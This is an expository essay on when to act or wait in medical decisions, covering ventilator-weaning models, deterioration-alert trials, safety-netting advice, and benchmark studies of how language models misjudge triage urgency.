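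Earlier systems for ventilation mostly rewarded survival alone. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, used a more detailed reward, with data from 12,572 patients in Europe and the United States. Their system chooses six ventilator settings, such as oxygen level and breath size, and does not decide when to extubate. But its reward includes the harms of both early and late removal, so it shows how a developer might build a system that does:

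- At each hour, the system earns up to 1 point for keeping readings such as blood oxygen and blood pressure within safe ranges.
- It loses 1 point for every hour on the ventilator.
- It earns more for ventilator-free days, which are the days out of roughly the first month that a surviving patient spends off the ventilator. If the patient needs reintubation, only the days between extubation and reintubation count.

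The last of these implicitly sets a cost ratio. Suppose the limit is 28 days. A patient successfully extubated on day 4 scores 24. If the team waits until day 5, he scores 23, a loss of 1. If the team extubates him on day 4 and he needs the tube again on day 5, he scores 1, a loss of 23. A failed extubation therefore counts as much as 23 unnecessary days on the ventilator, which is within the defensible range of 5 to 30. On day 20, however, the ratio is only 7. A system trained on this part of the reward would take more risks with patients who had been on the ventilator for weeks, although there is no obvious reason why a failed extubation would harm them less.

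How often the system receives the reward also matters. Yousuf and colleagues give the reward for ventilator-free days every hour, because a single reward at the end either overwhelmed the hourly readings or had too little influence on early decisions. But hourly rewards can add up to more over a longer stay. With a 30-day limit, ten days at 20 points a day totals 200, while five days at 25 points a day totals 125. The point lost for each hour works against this, and the values the system learned did tend to be higher for shorter stays. A developer should still test any reward on a few invented patients to see which patient scores best.

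#### Why estimates for an untried policy are fragile

Testing a new policy by letting it control a patient's ventilator would be unethical, so developers first estimate its value from the same kind of records. Yousuf and colleagues compared three versions of their system with the clinicians' own decisions. They also measured how closely each version's choices resembled combinations of states and actions in the data.

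| Version of the system | Similarity to the records (higher is closer) | Estimated gain over the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| HybridIQL | −0.4 | 1.93 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.5 | 3.41 |
| HybridEDAC | −38.1 | 5.81 |

All three appear to beat the clinicians, but the estimated benefit grows as the policy moves further from what clinicians did. For an action that hardly any clinician took, the estimate rests on a few cases or on guesswork. Some of those guesses are too high, and a program that always picks the highest value will tend to pick them. The recursion then passes the error back to earlier steps. When the researchers replaced exact settings with ranges and converted them back, most estimates became far too high or did not converge.

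The longer the hospital stay, the fewer patients there are whose care matches a new policy throughout. If the policy agrees with clinicians on 80% of decisions and each match is independent, only about 11% of patients will have had ten matching decisions in a row. Those patients are also unlikely to be typical, because clinicians choose treatments based on each patient's condition (confounding by indication).

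Yousuf and colleagues favor HybridIQL, the version closest to the records, which seems sensible. But a policy close to the records is also close to the clinicians' habits. For extubation, the most valuable advice would be to remove a tube on a day when clinicians usually leave it in, and those are the days with the least evidence. The same caution applies to the benefit that Cheng and colleagues estimated for extubation decisions in Singapore. As of October 2026, de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, still describe the evidence for reinforcement learning in ventilation as largely retrospective.

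### Automated ventilation and the weaning dashboard

A prediction helps a patient only if it improves what staff do. ACTiVE, the first large randomized trial of automated ventilation, shows how hard this is. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 1,201 adults in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Half were on a ventilator that continuously adjusted its own settings, and the rest received ordinary ventilation under a detailed protocol.

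The automated ventilator works from physiological formulas and preset targets, not from a model trained on past patients. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* says the ventilator also handled much of the weaning. It detected spontaneous breaths, gradually reduced its support, and restored it if the patient struggled. It could also run a 30-minute breathing trial and stop it if the patient was failing. Clinicians still decided when to remove the tube.

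Patients had a median of 16.7 ventilator-free days with automation and 16.3 without, and the difference was not significant. Among survivors, ventilation lasted 3.3 days with automation and 2.6 without. The uncertainty interval for that difference runs from about zero to 1.4 days longer with automation, so any shortening was probably very small. Death rates within 28 days were also similar, at 37.2% with automation and 36.5% without.

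Automated ventilation did seem to manage the settings better. In the 13% of patients with enough data, those on automated ventilation were less likely to have settings in a range the researchers considered critical. This didn't lead to earlier extubation or better survival.

The comparison group may explain part of the result. Staff in both groups checked whether patients were ready for extubation at least three times a day, and earlier trials found that even protocols with only daily checks shorten ventilation. Automation might help more in a hospital with too few staff to check so often, but this trial didn't test that. It also didn't test advice about extubation itself. A machine that finds a patient ready at 3 a.m. may make no difference if doctors still remove tubes at the same times of day.

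A dashboard at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan looks much more successful. It showed staff predictions of whether a patient was ready to start weaning and whether they would manage without the ventilator. Chen and colleagues, who belong to the group that built it, state that the dashboard reduced intubation time by about 21 hours. That would be a large benefit, comparable to that of some weaning protocols.

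But this result comes from one hospital and lacks a randomized comparison, so it could have other explanations. Patients may have been less ill after the dashboard arrived, or staff may have been trying to extubate sooner anyway. Deaths also shorten the average time on a ventilator. Even if the dashboard was responsible, a simple daily reminder to consider weaning might have worked as well as the predictions. The 21-hour difference justifies a randomized trial, ideally with a third group that gets only reminders. De Lazzaro and colleagues conclude that there is still little prospective evidence that weaning models shorten ventilation or prevent reintubation.

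### Trials of deterioration and sepsis alerts

Alerts for ward patients have had more testing, and one, the CONCERN system, has apparently saved lives. It predicts deterioration from how nurses record their observations. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes, sometimes well before the vital signs change. Clinicians' habits are a nuisance in most models, but CONCERN uses them as evidence and shows its prediction to the whole team as a green, yellow or red icon, updated every hour.

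Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not. The trial later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, describe a smaller trial at the University of Virginia, which tested a screen showing how each patient's risk was changing. A third trial tested feedback to doctors instead of an alert. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to check soon after treatment whether care had met a US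 quality standard for sepsis.

| | CONCERN | Virginia risk display | Sepsis feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60,893 hospital stays | 10,422 hospital visits | 301 patients |
| Effect on care | More unplanned transfers to intensive care: 505 against 377 | No specific response required | Compliance with the standard: 82.9% against 70.1% |
| Effect on patients | Fewer deaths: 181 (0.55%) against 265 (0.95%) | No improvement in time free of serious deterioration | No significant effect on intensive care admissions or 30-day deaths |

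NEJM Journal Watch estimates that CONCERN prevented one death for every 250 patients. The average hospital stay also fell from 172.7 hours to 157.9. Moving patients to intensive care sooner may have saved some of them, which would mean that usual care was escalating too late.

Rossetti and colleagues counted deaths in a way that makes the effect look somewhat too certain. The analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so a death counted only if the patient had not already had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer. If the icon prompted staff to move a dying patient to intensive care and he died there anyway, his death would not be counted. This probably explains only part of the reduction, because in the raw figures there were about 18 more transfers and 40 fewer deaths per 10,000 stays. Counting all deaths in hospital, whatever happened first, would show how much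 it explains.

The Virginia trial has a different weakness. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display, and Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that sicker patients tended to be moved to those beds. The analysis then excluded those patients, which undermined the randomization. The staff evidently thought the display was useful, but the trial can't show whether they were right. Both CONCERN and the Virginia system used quiet displays that nobody had to acknowledge, so the type of display alone doesn't explain why their results differed.

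In the sepsis trial, doctors followed the standard more often, but patients did not measurably benefit, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The trial had 301 patients, so it could have detected only a very large change in deaths. Still, the result resembles that of the EPOCH trial, in which a bedside warning score for children reduced serious deterioration but not deaths.

Intensive care transfers are a poor measure of success for these systems because a good alert can increase or decrease them. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) linked an alert at one hospital to a 10.4-point drop in a combined measure of emergency team calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests. The study treated fewer transfers as a benefit, perhaps because early treatment on the ward made some unnecessary.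 In CONCERN, more transfers accompanied fewer deaths. In the trial *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, patients with high-risk heart tracings received more intensive care after an alert, and 0.2% died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% without an alert. Few patients died, so the size of that benefit is very uncertain. An evaluation of escalation advice should therefore measure deaths or lasting harm and report transfers separately.

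Some alert studies are too weak to show whether alerts help. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compares alerted patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours with those they didn't. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, may have been counted in the second group, which would make responding look protective even if it did nothing. This immortal-time bias also distorts comparisons of early and late extubation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a better test in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for a trial that introduces a cardiac-arrest prediction system to different groups in random order.

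### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, when too many alarms turn out to be false. Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review in which staff using statistical models had to investigate 4.9 alerts for each true deterioration, compared with 7.1 for older point scores. Rarer events produce far more false alarms for each true one. In the cardiac-arrest study, roughly 46 of the 2,906 patients who triggered an alert had an arrest, or about one in 63, although staff may have prevented some arrests by responding. In 2026, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that a sepsis model gave some advance warning but had a false-positive rate high enough to limit its usefulness.

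The one-shot threshold formula doesn't account for alert fatigue, because it gives every false alarm the same weight. One unnecessary check on a patient takes a few minutes and is clearly worth it if a fifth of alerts are real. But each extra alert also makes staff less likely to respond to the next one. Suppose one setting catches 70% of deteriorating patients and staff respond to 90% of its alerts. A more sensitive setting catches 90%, but produces so many alerts that staff respond to only half. The first setting gets help to 63% of deteriorating patients and the second to 45%.

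A developer can reduce repeated alarms without changing the model. Hüser and colleagues' system, for example, sends no more alarms for four hours after each one. This is reasonable if someone responded to the first alarm, but risky if nobody did. The cut-off for raising an alarm should also depend on how many alerts the staff can handle. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach. A night shift with half the nurses may need a higher cut-off than the day shift, even though the patients are just as ill.

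## Wording advice to act or to wait

Advice to wait needs more detail than an alert, which only has to bring someone to the bedside, because waiting makes sense only with a plan for when to decide again and what would settle the decision.

### What advice to wait should contain

The worked extubation example had a patient with a 30% chance of being unready to breathe on his own. Waiting a day for another test was slightly better than removing the tube at once or starting a further course of ventilation. An advisor could word that conclusion badly:

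> Not ready for extubation. Continue ventilation and reassess as appropriate.

The first sentence is misleading, since he is more likely to be ready than not. The second sets no time, so nobody will notice if the reassessment doesn't happen. A better version would be:

> Leave the tube in today and decide again at 9 a.m. tomorrow. Extubation today has about a 30% chance of failing. He has another test at 8 a.m. If it finds no problem, the risk falls to about 9% and he should come off the ventilator. If it finds a problem, the risk rises to about 77% and he needs a further course of ventilation. Bring the test forward if he is fully awake and coughing strongly this afternoon. Call the duty doctor at once if he needs more than 50% oxygen or the tube seems blocked. If he is ready today, waiting means one unnecessary day on the ventilator. This advice assumes that a failed extubation is as harmful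 as 8 to 18 such days.

The better version gives the current probability, the result that would change the decision, when the team will have it, and the review time. It also lists the signs that call for earlier action and what the patient loses if waiting proves wrong. The review time is separate from the time of the test because tests run late, and the team still has to decide at 9 a.m. if nobody has done the test. Whoever is on duty needs to be able to check the warning signs. For example, a night nurse can read an oxygen setting, but if the instruction is "call if he gets worse," she has to guess how much worse he should be before she calls.

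The last sentence of the advice comes from the same calculation as before. Let C be the harm of a failed extubation, measured in unnecessary days on the ventilator. For this patient, the expected costs are:

Extubate today: 0.3C

Start the further course today: 3

Wait for the test: 1.93 + 0.06C

Waiting is the best choice only when C is between about 8 and 18. Below that range the team should extubate today, and above it the team should start the further course. A doctor who thinks a failed extubation is only as bad as five extra days can see without any arithmetic that the advice to wait doesn't apply.

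### Safety-netting and delayed prescriptions

Family doctors give similar advice to patients they send home, and call it safety-netting. In *The Inner Consultation* (1987), the British doctor Roger Neighbour reduced it to three questions for doctors to ask themselves: what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

Francis, Butler and colleagues (2009) tested a booklet for parents in *Effect of using an interactive booklet about childhood respiratory tract infections in primary care consultations*. It explained how long such illnesses usually last and which signs meant the child should be seen again. The trial included 558 children at 61 general practices in England and Wales. Doctors and nurses in half the practices learned to go through the booklet with parents. They prescribed antibiotics to 19.5% of children, compared with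 40.8% in the other practices. Within two weeks, 12.9% of children in the booklet group had returned, compared with 16.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

So the booklet roughly halved antibiotic use without a detectable rise in return visits. Parents who received it were also less likely to say they would see a doctor about a similar illness in future (55.3% against 76.4%). That is a good result only if the next illness is mild, and the trial was far too small to show whether the warning signs brought seriously ill children back sooner.

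In delayed prescribing, the doctor not only advises waiting but also lets the patient get antibiotics later without a new appointment. *Delayed antibiotic prescribing strategies for respiratory tract infections in primary care* (Little, Moore and colleagues, 2014) tested several ways of doing this in the UK. Doctors judged that 333 of the 889 patients needed antibiotics at once, and the researchers randomized the other 556. A Spanish trial of 405 adults, *Prescription Strategies in Acute Uncomplicated Respiratory Infections* (de la Poza Abad, Mas Dalmau and colleagues, 2016), also randomized some patients to immediate treatment. The table shows how many patients used antibiotics.

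| What the doctor offered | UK trial | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 26% | 12% |
| A prescription to collect later if needed | 33% | 23% |
| A prescription to take home, with advice to wait | 39% | 33% |
| Antibiotics at once | 97% (not randomized) | 91% |

Between 61% and 77% of patients with these delayed prescriptions never used antibiotics. In the UK trial, symptoms were about equally severe across the different versions of waiting. In the Spanish trial, severe symptoms lasted longer with no prescription, an average of 4.7 days compared with 3.6 days with immediate antibiotics. Neither trial was large enough to rule out a small increase in rare complications.

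Patients used fewer antibiotics when they had to go and collect the prescription, though the UK differences could be due to chance. If the effect is real, small obstacles change what people do with the same advice. An obstacle is useful when most people will recover anyway. When a patient could deteriorate within hours, the advisor should make acting as easy as possible, for example by giving the number to call and telling the patient they don't need to check with anyone first.

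### Whether good advice survives the conversation

In those trials a clinician had examined the patient and could check that the patient understood the advice. A language model depends on what the user types and can't see what the user does afterwards. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much information is lost between the user and the model.

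The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were the patient at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student has a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually an internet search. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

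| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 65.7–73.2% | – |
| Participants after the conversation | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The first column shows that relevant conditions were lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they were given the whole scenario, which suggests that they weren't getting all the facts. Even when a model did name one, participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

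For a timing decision, the second column matters more. Participants who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as those who didn't, and both groups tended to underestimate the urgency. But even with all the facts, the models chose the right level only 56.3% of the time, so in many conversations they had no good advice to pass on.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's opening message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

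Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers concluded current language models are not ready for direct patient care. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, goes further and advises patients not to use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage. But the trial found neither benefit nor harm from using the models to judge urgency. It found harm only in naming conditions, where the odds of success were 1.76 times higher for people without a model.

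The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or worry about it more. The models are old, too. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, four days after the paper appeared online. Newer models probably know more medicine, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem in naming conditions. A newer model would have to get more information from users and give them advice they remember and follow.

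Standard tests may not show whether a model does this. Models scored higher on exam-style questions than in the conversations in 26 of 30 comparisons, and language models playing patients also got better results than real people did. Developers could test an advisor's wording more directly by showing the advice to members of the public and asking what they would do, by when, and what would make them act sooner.

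### When to ask a question first

If users leave out important facts, the advisor can ask for them, but every question takes time, and a person having a heart attack shouldn't have to answer a long list of them. *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, by Liu and Gottron, treats this as a stopping problem, in which the advisor decides after each answer whether to ask again or give its advice. This decision has the same structure as whether to wait another day for a test, except that the delay is usually a minute or two.

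Suppose that someone at home reports chest discomfort. For illustration, let a needless trip to the emergency department cost 1 and failing to send someone who needs to go cost 20. The advisor can ask whether the pain spreads to the arm or comes with sweating. Suppose that 80% of people who need emergency care would say yes, as would 15% of those who don't, and that the time taken costs 0.05. If p is the chance that this person needs emergency care, the expected costs are:

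Send now: 1 − p

Advise waiting: 20p

Ask, then send only if the answer is yes: 0.05 + (0.2 × 20)p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.20 + 3.85p

If the advisor can ask one question, asking is best when p is between 1.2% and 16.5%. Below 1.2%, the advisor should tell the person to wait and explain what to watch for. Above 16.5%, it should send the person in without asking, because even a reassuring answer wouldn't justify the risk and the delay.

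If p starts at 10%, a yes raises it to 37%, and the person should go. A no lowers it to 2.5%, which is still high enough to justify another question of the same quality. A second no lowers it to 0.6%, and the advisor should stop asking. If each answer took much longer, perhaps because the user replies only every few hours, and the delay carried a loss of 0.5, a question would be worthwhile only when p was between 4.0% and 7.2%.

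An advisor can sometimes ask a question and give advice at the same time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, tells them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question and, where they can, to start on the task while asking. In an emergency, the advisor can tell the person to call an ambulance and then ask which medicines they take, since the answer will help the crew but won't change the advice to call.

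A real advisor doesn't know the figures in the example. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, describes the same difficulty in any search. People should stop looking when the best option they have found is worth more than continuing, but to judge that, they need to estimate the value of options they haven't found yet.

Liu and Gottron try to train this judgement into the model. They report that untrained models often stop too early or too late. Their method, CaRT, automatically labels existing examples of reasoning by whether the model had enough information at that point, then trains the model on those labels. They say it works in simulated medical conversations, but this calls for caution because Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not behave like real ones. A real user may misunderstand the question, answer a different one or close the app.

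### Who should weigh the harms

Once the advisor has the facts, someone still has to weigh the harm of acting too early against the harm of acting too late.

The advisor can do this itself by recommending an option, based on a default weighting that favours safety. This quickly tells the user what to do. The main objection is that the recommendation hides a value judgement. A team that sees only "wait" can't tell how harmful the developers considered a failed extubation. Villiger cites early evidence that advice from ChatGPT can influence people as much as advice from a human expert, so one hidden weighting could affect many decisions.

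"Leaning towards safety" can also be ambiguous. For someone at home with chest pain, it means going to hospital. But a ventilated patient is at risk whether the tube stays in or comes out, so neither choice is obviously the safe one. An advisor can answer most of this objection by stating the range of harms for which its advice holds, because users who disagree with how it weighs those harms can then at least see the weighting.

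Another approach is to give the probabilities and let the user weigh them. Villiger offers some support for this. A rational choice needs both probabilities and values, and AI can often estimate the probabilities from past cases, but it may have no data on how much a particular person would value each outcome. However, the argument deliberately assumes a rational user who can judge roughly how accurate the AI is. Many people would hear "a 6% chance that you need emergency care" and stay at home, even though 6% is above the action threshold of 4.8% at a cost ratio of 20. Bean and colleagues' participants didn't receive probabilities, but they had trouble choosing between a few suggested conditions, which suggests they might have struggled with probabilities too.

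Clinicians are better placed to use a probability, but to decide whether to wait they also need to know what tomorrow's test could show.

The advisor could instead decline to recommend anything until someone states the harms, as Yamin and colleagues require when a prompt leaves out one of the costs. This keeps the developers' values out of the decision, but it causes delay in an emergency. The stopping rule shows when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose reasonable people put the cost ratio for chest pain anywhere from 10 to 100, which gives action thresholds from 9.1% down to 1.0%. If the chance that the person needs emergency care is 15%, every ratio in that range favors going, and asking about harms wastes time. If the chance is 3%, the recommendation depends on the ratio, and asking may be worthwhile.

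Even then, the user may not be able to answer. Villiger discusses "transformative" choices, in which people can't know beforehand how they would value an outcome, and argues that AI can't supply that knowledge. A patient who has never spent months on a ventilator may be unable to tell a doctor how bad it would be.

The advisor should normally give the public a recommendation and say plainly which mistake it is trying hardest to avoid. Declining to recommend makes more sense in a hospital, when the team has a few minutes and its answer would change the advice, as it would for the ventilated patient. The advisor should give clinicians the probability as well as the recommendation, and do the same for anyone else who asks.

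### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

General-purpose models also follow their developers' rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should by default direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, regardless of instructions from a business that uses it. It should never manipulate people by creating false urgency, and should express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

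An advisor can follow all these rules at once if it states the urgency of the action separately from the likelihood of the disease. "This is probably not your heart, but the chance is high enough that you should go to the emergency department now" is honest and urgent. It would be false to tell the same person that they are probably having a heart attack, even though that might get them there faster.

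Askell and colleagues also treat too much caution as a real harm. They write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and their examples of bad behavior include vague answers, needless warnings and poor responses to medical questions. They suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. They use this method mainly for requests that someone might misuse, but it also applies to questions about urgency. If 30 of 1,000 people who describe the same chest discomfort need emergency care, sending everyone means 970 needless trips, while telling everyone to wait means 30 missed emergencies. Sending everyone is better only if a missed emergency is more than about 32 times as harmful as a needless trip. Asking a good question would do better than either policy because it would split the 1,000 people into groups with different risks.

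Neither businesses nor users can override OpenAI's rules on imminent danger. Under these rules, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but in unclear cases it should wait for "sufficient signal" of danger. In one example, the assistant watches by video as someone cooks. It says nothing when the person steps away from a lit stove, but speaks up when black smoke rises from the pan. Waiting for such a signal would suit kidney failure, which usually gives warning, but not an infection that could turn into septic shock.

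Some of OpenAI's other guidance could make medical advice too weak. In its example of a strong smell of gas in a kitchen, the approved reply says the user "might consider leaving the area immediately", when "leave now" would be clearer. OpenAI also tells the assistant to avoid percentages unless someone requests them, and to give information on medical matters without definitive advice. A hospital developer can change both defaults. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates to the *Model Spec* mention no major change to any of these rules, though the August update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

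OpenAI also ranks possible answers. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. The ranking doesn't depend on which way an answer is wrong, so sending a healthy person to hospital counts the same as telling a person with a heart attack to rest. Giving no answer isn't neutral, because the person may wait.

OpenAI tells its models to prefer reversible actions, and Anthropic counts irreversibility toward a harm's severity. These rules mainly concern the model's own actions, such as deleting files or sending emails. A model that applied them to a patient at home might treat waiting as reversible even during a heart attack, when it isn't. Neither document specifies how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary hospital trip, so a model could follow all of these rules and still send far too many people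 to hospital, or far too few.

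## Checking which way language models err on urgency

Even if developers don't state how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless hospital trip, a model's advice favors one of these errors over the other. The simplest way to find out which is to give the model cases whose urgency doctors have agreed on and count the errors in each direction.

### ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran such a test on ChatGPT Health on January 9–11, 2026, days after its launch. Their study log lists the underlying model as GPT-5-mini with thinking on. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. They tested each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone such as a relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting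 care. Half of the 960 responses were to clear cases, where physicians had agreed on a single correct level of urgency.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Too urgent | Correct | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 64.8% | 35.2% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 0.8% | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 21.9% | 76.9% | 1.2% |
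| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | – | 48.4% | 51.6% |

The tool was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale and made large errors in both directions at the ends. The 51.6% under-triage rate, which got the most attention, comes from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. For these, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate was 17%, mostly because of the asthma case.

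One of the journal's reviewers noted that the 16 conditions hardly changed the results, so the 960 responses represent far fewer distinct situations. The 64.8% figure also comes from only four complaints, which were a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise and rectal bleeding in a young adult. The tool recommended more than home monitoring in 31 of 32 responses about the bleeding, though suggesting an appointment for that is hard to fault. With extra findings, the tool was too cautious in 34.4% of responses about these minor complaints, compared with 95.3% without them.

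Advice for clear cases did not change significantly when someone played the symptoms down. In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighboring urgency levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without it. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the acceptable range, so the remark mostly moved advice between the two acceptable levels. Race, gender and trouble getting care had no significant effect, but the uncertainty intervals were too wide to rule out an important one.

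The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed its suicide-crisis message, which directs people to a helpline. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes one of them calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the detailed counts look more erratic than inverted. The message appeared in 17% of responses when the person had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, 24% when the thoughts were active but without a method, and 6% when they were passive. In one high-risk scenario it appeared every time, but when the researchers added normal test results and vital signs, it never appeared.

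### Did the answer format cause the errors?

In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations often sounded more urgent than the option it chose. In one response, it described the attack as "unstable" and in need of prompt treatment, but chose the option to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The instructions required it to choose a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

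In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that these constraints had produced much of the under-triage. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17 scenarios of their own. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time with exam-style prompts, and 70.1% of the time with free-text answers to messages worded as a patient might write them.

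The asthma case showed a much larger effect. The researchers gave each model the same clinical facts 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times with a free-text answer:

| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
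| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

One possible reason is that the scale has no option between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. A model that would tell the patient to get treatment today has to choose a more urgent or less urgent option instead.

But a forced letter can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also ran two of the models on the original study's own prompts, using the versions without test results. Those prompts force a letter too, so the results can be set beside ChatGPT Health's:

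| Correct answers on the original prompts | Asthma | Diabetic ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

GPT-5.2 got everything right here, although it had failed most of the forced-letter trials on the reply's version of the asthma case. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, and its answers varied most when the prompt included someone playing down the symptoms. So small changes in how a case is written matter at least as much as forcing a letter answer, and they affect models differently.

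Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health, a product in public use, gave dangerously weak advice about one worsening asthma attack almost every time under one set of instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that a model's measured error rate on a single case can go from 100% to zero when only the answer format changes. They could not test whether ChatGPT Health would have done better in free text, because it was unavailable in their region. They also used language models to write their scenarios and score the free-text answers, and the two scoring models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were among the models tested.

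Neither study measured how often ChatGPT Health under-triages real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues told reviewers that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real people give less complete information than a written vignette. That is plausible, and Bean and colleagues' participants did leave out important facts. But in a real conversation the tool can also ask questions, which the test did not allow, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

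### AcuityBench: letters against conversation

Two emergencies are too few to establish whether a model tends to overstate or understate urgency. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 914 cases from five public sources, including health conversations, posts from an online medical forum and the ChatGPT Health vignettes, and put them all on the same four-level scale. Five emergency physicians independently rated each case whose original label did not fit the scale.

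The main results cover 527 cases with a single agreed urgency level, about half of them emergencies. Twelve models answered each case five times as a letter and five times in ordinary conversation. For the conversations, another model, GPT-4.1, judged how urgent the advice was. The table shows six of the models, with errors as a share of all 527 cases.

| Model | Letter: too urgent | Letter: not urgent enough | Conversation: too urgent | Conversation: not urgent enough |
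|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

All 12 models gave less urgent advice in conversation than when choosing a lettered answer. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of cases where its advice was not urgent enough more than tripled. In the reply's asthma case, free text instead made three models' advice more urgent. AcuityBench is the better guide to what usually happens because it has 262 clear emergencies and the reply's experiment had one, but the asthma result shows that individual cases can go the other way.

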